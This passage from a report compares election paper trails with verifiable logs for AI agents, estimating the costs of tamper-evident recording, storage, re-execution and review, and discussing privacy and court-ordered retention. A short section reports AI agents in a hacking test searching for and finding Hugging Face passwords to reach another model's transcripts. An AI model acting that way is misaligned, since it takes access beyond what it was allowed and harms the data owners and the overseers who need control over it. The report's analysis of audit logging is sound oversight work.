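In most of the other cases, they would get three different answers and know they had to count again. The extra counters therefore help mainly by revealing errors, and the office needs a rule for resolving those errors.

A second experiment, reported by Goggin, Byrne and colleagues in *Comparing the Auditability of Optical Scan, Voter Verified Paper Audit Trail*, compared rolls with optical scan ballots and with video records from Prime III, a system that recorded the voting machine's screen. The 28 volunteers averaged 73 years old, which made them more like typical poll workers. They counted correctly 65 percent of the time with optical scan ballots, 45 percent with rolls, and 23.7 percent with video. The rolls were also the slowest to count, because people had to cut them up first.

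The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The average error in a candidate's total was also modest, at 0.9 percent for scanner ballots, 1.4 percent for rolls and 2.7 percent for video. Errors of that size would matter in a very close race but would rarely hide a machine that had switched one vote in ten.

Goggin and Byrne estimated that three people counting one race for all 673,740 of Cuyahoga County's 2004 voters would need 4,155 to 4,772 hours, and they doubted that such a check was practical. Cobb's figures imply about $7.20 per hour of work, so the count would have cost $30,000 to $34,000, or about 5 cents per voter. A large county could afford that in a disputed race. The experiments are better evidence against thermal rolls and careless procedures than against hand counts in general.

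### Voters who cannot read or mark paper

Paper creates a different problem for voters who can't see it or hold a pen. With a DRE, a blind voter can listen to the choices through headphones and vote without help. Many had previously needed another person to mark the ballot, so their vote wasn't secret. The Congressional Research Service recognized in a 2004 report that DREs had helped address problems of access.

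Disability organizations objected to laws that would require paper. If the law replaced DREs with hand-marked ballots, some disabled voters would lose the independence they had just gained. If it added printers, sighted voters could use the printout to check the machine, but blind voters could not.

Supporters of paper replied that disabled voters also needed a record that someone could recount, because the audio on a paperless DRE comes from the same software that stores the vote. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, wanted accuracy, a meaningful recount and full access "in the same system". It urged the state to try new equipment that would let disabled voters mark a paper ballot privately and without help.

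The objection was strongest where the only alternative to a paperless DRE was a ballot marked by hand. Ballot-marking devices let a voter use headphones or a touchscreen and still produce a paper ballot. Leon County, Florida, chose such devices partly because federal law required every precinct to have either a touchscreen or a specially equipped scanning device for disabled voters. Computerwoche's *Diebold machines voted out by Florida county* reports that county commissioners voted 7–0 for the change, which cost about $1.2 million and let them avoid paperless touchscreens.

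Florida's 2007 law did less for disabled voters. It required paper for most people by 2008 but let counties keep disabled voters on DREs until 2012, as the ACLU pointed out. The governor's budget proposal had included printers for those machines, according to Government Technology's *Florida to Replace Touch-Screen Voting Machines with Optical-Scan Equipment*. In counties that used the exemption without adding printers, the state saved money by leaving disabled voters without the paper record it gave everyone else. If only one person at a polling place used the DRE, its total could reveal how that person voted.

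Providing access doesn't require a ballot-marking device for every voter. At Verified Voting's prices, one for each of Georgia's 3,000 polling places would cost between $8.1 million and $13.5 million, or at most about $2 per registered voter. But many places have made the devices their main voting method. These places had about 2 percent of voters in 2018 and 18 percent in 2020, according to Niesse, and the Bipartisan Policy Center put the share at 27 percent for 2026.

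These devices resolved most of the conflict between paper ballots and accessibility for disabled voters. A blind voter still needs a machine to read the printed ballot aloud, and a voter who can't handle paper may need help putting it in the scanner. When everyone is given the devices, voters who could have marked their ballots by hand depend on software to do it.

### The price of having no record

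North Carolina nearly held a statewide election because Carteret County had lost 4,438 votes. In January 2005, county officials expected the election to cost more than $16,000 in Martin County, $12,000 to $15,000 in Beaufort, about $4,500 in Washington and $3,000 to $4,000 in Hyde. Clayborne (2005), in *Offended Democrat says Cobb should concede race*, put the total for the state's 100 counties in the millions, with poll workers' pay perhaps the largest expense.

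If Carteret had kept paper copies of the missing votes, counting every race on them at Cobb County's later rate would have cost about $13,000. That comparison overstates the savings from paper, because counties have to buy equipment and store ballots for every election, and few elections end like Carteret's. But nobody knows how often paperless machines changed votes unnoticed, so the number of known disputes is a minimum.

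The legal costs are harder to estimate, and nobody appears to have totaled them for the Sarasota dispute. In Georgia, a federal lawsuit that began in 2017 over the state's paperless machines was still going on in November 2023, and by then also covered the ballot-marking devices that had replaced them. Paper would not have prevented all of that litigation.

Lost confidence is even harder to put a price on, and there was less of it than critics of DREs might expect. In Georgia's 2006 trial, 86.9 percent of the voters interviewed were very or somewhat confident in the state's paperless machines, compared with 89.4 percent for the machines with printers. Yet 82.4 percent wanted a paper trail, so most seem to have wanted one even though they trusted the paperless machines. The state noted, however, that nobody had told them what it would cost.

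Public confidence can fall quickly after a disputed result. Within months of the Sarasota election, Florida's governor, Charlie Crist, asked for $32.5 million to give the state a paper trail and said his goal was to increase voter confidence. People who had no part in the mistake may also have to pay for it. Mort Hurst, who chaired the Martin County commissioners, said "We did our election right" and thought the state should cover the cost of North Carolina's new election.

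## What verifiable AI logs would cost

Cobb County knew the cost of a hand count to the cent because it had done one. No large AI company appears to have published a comparable figure for verifiable logs, so any estimate has to rely on small experiments, published traffic figures and one expensive investigation. These sources suggest that sealing and storing the records is cheap, but that reading them is expensive and intrudes on the privacy of the people whose conversations are in the log.

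### Sealing each entry

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their tamper-evident recorder on one computer, using invented streams of 10,000 agent actions. Ordinary logging took a median of 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 272 bytes per action. The full recorder took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, a difference of about 27 microseconds before rounding.

The median leaves out the slowest step. After every hundred actions, the recorder closes a batch and signs a message to the outside anchor, which takes about 30 milliseconds. The average time per action is therefore

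(99 × 0.048 + 30) / 100 ≈ 0.35 milliseconds

or 3.5 seconds for the whole stream. An agent that took one action a second would need almost three hours to produce it. When the researchers replayed five real coding runs, the recorder added a median of only 14 microseconds. Those runs had just 38 actions between them, but even a tenfold error would hardly matter.

Anchoring the log on a public blockchain can be cheap or expensive. From 100 transactions on a test network, the researchers projected that anchoring 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Fees on both vary with demand. The cost depends on the number of anchors and not the number of actions, so a company could combine the hashes from all its agents in one Merkle tree and anchor the top hash once a minute. On the cheaper network, this would come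 to

1,440 × $0.0023 ≈ $3.30 a day

however many agents it ran.

### Storing the text

A useful log also needs the text that the model read and wrote, which takes far more space than the seal. We can estimate how much from Google's token count. The company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to its chief executive in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026).

1. Divided by 30, this is about 107 trillion tokens a day.
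2. A token of English text averages about four characters, or four bytes, so a day's text would fill about 427 terabytes.
3. Six months of it, the minimum period in the EU AI Act, would fill about 78,000 terabytes.
4. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, close to what cloud companies have charged for standard storage, keeping that much would cost about $1.6 million a month, or $19 million a year.

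Google expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, so the storage would add about 0.01 percent.

The total is a poor measure of what agents do. It covers all of Google's AI products, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such figures mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage. A narrower measure is the traffic that developers send to Google's models from their own software. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, up 40 percent in three months. That is about 184 terabytes of text a day, and at that growth rate the storage needed would almost quadruple in a year.

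Backup copies would raise the cost, and so would images and video, which need more bytes per token. But agents' logs contain a lot of repetition. At each step the harness usually sends the model everything that has happened so far, so the first step of a 40-step task passes through the model 40 times. If each of k steps adds the same amount of text, the model processes

(k + 1) / 2

times as much text as there is to store. For 40 steps, a log that kept each passage once would be about 20 times smaller than the token count suggests.

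### Running the model again

The cost of re-execution depends on the cost of the original run. Pichai said that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day and could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80 percent of that work to one of Google's cheaper models. A company can't save more than it spends, so that 80 percent must cost over $1 billion a year and all of the work over $1.25 billion, or at least $3.42 per million tokens. This is only a rough guide, because Pichai was selling the cheaper model.

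If B is the yearly bill, s the share of outputs that an auditor checks, and c the cost of checking an output relative to producing it, re-execution adds

s × c × B

The value of c is about 1 for an ordinary re-run, lower for Karvonen and colleagues' method, and at least 70 for Anthropic's zero-knowledge proofs. The table applies these figures to a company that processes a trillion tokens a day and has a bill of $1.25 billion.

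| Task | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| Anchoring once a minute on a cheap network | $1,200 |
| Keeping the last six months of text | $180,000 |
| Re-running 1 percent of outputs | $12.5 million |
| Proving 1 percent of outputs with zero-knowledge proofs | $875 million |

Few audits would need to check as much as 1 percent of outputs. A sample of 4,600 would almost certainly catch a fault that affects one output in 1,000, and re-running the sample would cost about $160 if each output involved 10,000 tokens.

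The auditor also needs the old model. The 401-billion-parameter model that Anthropic used to test its proofs would fill about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which costs $16 a month to store at the price assumed above. Keeping a model runnable is harder than storing it, because the company must preserve the software that ran it and have suitable chips for as long as someone might ask for a check. If auditors can wait a day or two, the company can load the model only when they need it instead of leaving expensive chips idle.

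Some models, such as the one OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face attack, may also be dangerous to run or valuable to steal.

### Who would keep the second record

The prototype recorder is about 1,500 lines of code, so the software itself isn't a large expense. Connecting it to a company's other systems would take more work. Each entry has fields for what the model proposed, which policy applied, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, which sources and software the agent used, and any other agent that assigned the task. Many harnesses don't have all this information. For example, an entry can't name the person who approved an email unless the approval system passes the name on, and Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver also sign it.

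A separate gateway has to carry all the traffic between the harness and the model. For a company that processes a trillion tokens a day, the traffic averages about 46 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection could handle. Closing every other route out of the harness's network is more work. Anyone who uses Dai and colleagues' comparison program must also update its exemptions whenever a log format changes.

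A timestamping company or a shared public log could hold the hashes cheaply, but both sides of a dispute would have to accept it in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on an outsider. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. An outsider holding the hashes would not have the log's text, so if the operator lost the text, the hashes would prove only that a log had existed.

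The company that provides the model already receives the text, so it could most easily keep a second copy. But OpenAI normally deletes business customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days, and it never stores them for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. A supplier who discovered a wrong delivery date five weeks later would find the copy already deleted. Six months of storage would cost little, but many customers chose these terms because they didn't want a copy to exist.

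Firms that already have to keep records may find verifiable AI logs easier to adopt. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that US securities regulators have no retention rule specific to AI. But according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers, existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI did the work. A broker that archives its employees' email could store an AI agent's email in the same archive.

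### Reading the logs

METR spent about $400,000 in credits investigating the Hugging Face attack, or roughly $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts. The credits also covered experiments and work on the agents' message board, so analyzing the transcripts alone cost less. By comparison, storing the transcripts for six months would cost about $3, assuming they averaged five million tokens each and filled 26 gigabytes in total.

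Reading that much text once would cost about $22,000 at $3.42 per million tokens. METR's bill was probably so much higher because its AI analysts, often working in large groups, reread the material many times. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three investigators could check thoroughly.

At METR's rate, a company with 100,000 agent runs a day would spend $30 million a day to review them all. Routine review therefore has to rely on samples, simple automatic checks and cheaper models, with close reading reserved for serious incidents. Dai and colleagues' mechanical comparison is useful because it doesn't need a model to read anything.

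Better-organized logs also take less work to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in an invented log and asked which safety check had examined the destructive command. A keyword search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one relevant, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the right entry. The researchers chose both the questions and the fields, so a real investigation would probably benefit less. Labels also can't show why an agent acted, which was one of the questions METR's team had to answer by reading.

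### The order to keep deleted chats

A copyright case shows how keeping logs can harm the people whose chats they record. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organizations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs claimed, among other things, that people were using ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and they wanted the chat logs as evidence.

OpenAI let users delete their chats and promised to remove them from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company may still have to keep a chat for legal or security reasons. The news organizations suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete the evidence.

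In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymize them. By May OpenAI still hadn't said it would. On May 13 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

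OpenAI (2025) objected that the news organizations could sample from the tens of billions of chats it already had. It said they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted was irrelevant to their claims. It also argued that full compliance would take months of engineering, at a cost left blank in the public copy of its filing. But OpenAI had begun saving the text of chats and developers' requests within weeks of the order, and the court accepted that as sufficient for the time being. The engineering burden was therefore smaller than the objection suggests, and OpenAI's argument about privacy was stronger.

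District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright.

The two sides agreed to end the general duty. It stopped on September 26, after about four and a half months, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites that the news organizations had listed.

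The news organizations later obtained a sample of the chats that OpenAI routinely kept. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld orders to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to search for relevant chats and hand over only those. When it complied, OpenAI masked private information and limited what the newspaper could copy or print, according to the company's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

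The users who deleted their chats had no part in the lawsuit, and OpenAI had not broken its promise, which had always included an exception for legal duties. But for several months, a user who relied on that promise would have been wrong to think their deleted chats were gone. The order didn't affect customers whose text OpenAI never stored. Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, because paying customers could move to a provider whose retention promises had not been overridden by a court.

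A logging law would make retention permanent for the records it covered. It would also create evidence for purposes unrelated to AI safety, because a divorce lawyer or a police force could ask a court for the logs.

### Retention and data minimisation

European data protection law limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and they may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. A duty to log doesn't directly contradict this, since investigating faults is a purpose. But data minimisation requires someone to decide in advance what is necessary, which is hard to reconcile with an auditor's wish to record everything because they don't know what will go wrong.

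The log of an agent that rejected a job applicant in January may contain the applicant's work history, home address and perhaps a note about an illness. The applicant might reasonably want the employer to delete this information in February, then need it in August to show that the agent counted the illness against them. Other applicants' records would help show whether the agent treated them differently, but those applicants may want their records deleted.

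The conflict is smaller when outsiders hold only hashes, but a hash can reveal a short entry. Anyone who knew that an entry was a ten-digit phone number could hash all ten billion possibilities in seconds on a modern graphics chip and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

The operator can also encrypt the text and disclose only selected entries. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, a master secret produces a key for each batch, and each batch key produces a key for each entry in it. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys, which can't decrypt the others. The auditor decrypts each entry, computes its hash and checks that it belongs to the batch the operator anchored, so the operator can't substitute different text.

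Encryption also lets the operator delete text without breaking the seal. If the operator destroys an entry's key, nobody can read the entry, but its hash remains and the rest of the chain still passes every check. The operator must also not keep the batch key or any master secret that could regenerate it, since either could be used to produce the entry's key again. Destroying the batch key would make the other entries in the batch unreadable unless the operator had first re-encrypted them with new keys. Whether this legally counts as erasure depends on the country and on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

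The system leaves the name of the tool and the time of each action unencrypted, which may reveal that someone consulted a medical service at three in the morning. An auditor also has to know which entries to ask for, and a harmful plan may be visible only across hundreds of them. Selective disclosure works only while the operator cooperates and nobody else can compel it to disclose more. A court can order a company to keep its batch keys, just as it can order it to keep deleted chats, and with a batch key it could read every entry in that batch.

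### Thieves and competitors

A large store of logs attracts thieves, and companies sometimes fail to secure it. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem, but criminals could have found it before Wiz did.

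AI agents may also try to obtain logs. METR traced the agents' search for Hugging Face passwords to one agent that had noticed a restricted dataset on the site. The dataset contained another AI model's transcripts from a similar hacking test, which the agent thought might be useful. Another agent found two working credentials the next day. Every copy of a log gives a thief another place to try, so an independent copy must be at least as secure as the original.

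Developers also have a commercial reason to restrict access. A detailed transcript can reveal a model's hidden instructions, how long the company lets agents run and how the model reasons, and competitors could train their own models to imitate that reasoning. OpenAI removed details of this kind from METR's public report, including part of one agent's name and how it had trained and used the main model. Bindschaedler and colleagues left the chain of thought out of their recorder, partly because of such concerns and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

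These are good reasons to limit publication, but weaker reasons to withhold a record from an auditor. METR's team read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and the company's secrets stayed out of the published report. The New York Times case shows that a company can let an opponent inspect logs while restricting what the opponent copies.

If the operator hashes each part of a log entry separately, it can withhold the chain of thought and still prove that the rest is unchanged. Readers can see that something is missing, and a court that later obtains the full text can confirm that it is the text the operator originally hashed. But the hashes can't show whether the operator had a good reason to withhold it. An operator might call an embarrassing passage a trade secret, so someone outside the company has to be able to read the passage and dispute that claim.

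### Adding the record later

Georgia couldn't attach printers to its touchscreen voting machines, so it had to replace the machines. AI companies have an easier task because they can add a recorder to a harness with a software update. But an update can't recover information that wasn't recorded in earlier runs, such as the times of individual actions that were missing from METR's transcripts. Recording each timestamp during the run would have taken about eight bytes.

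Privacy protections are also cheaper to include from the start. If a company encrypts each entry separately, it can later disclose or erase one without affecting the rest. But if it has mixed everyone's text together in ordinary files, it must first find every copy of an entry and separate it from other people's text, which was part of the work OpenAI complained about in court.

Other burdens of verifiable AI logs have no real counterpart in voting. Election officials can read one race on a ballot in a minute or two, and they can repeat the count without keeping an old scanner running. The ballots contain no trade secrets, although the machines' software may. Ballots can also sit in a county warehouse for 22 months without exposing anyone, because nobody should be able to tell who marked them. An agent's log from the same period could hold the letters, salaries and passwords of thousands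 of people, with their names attached.
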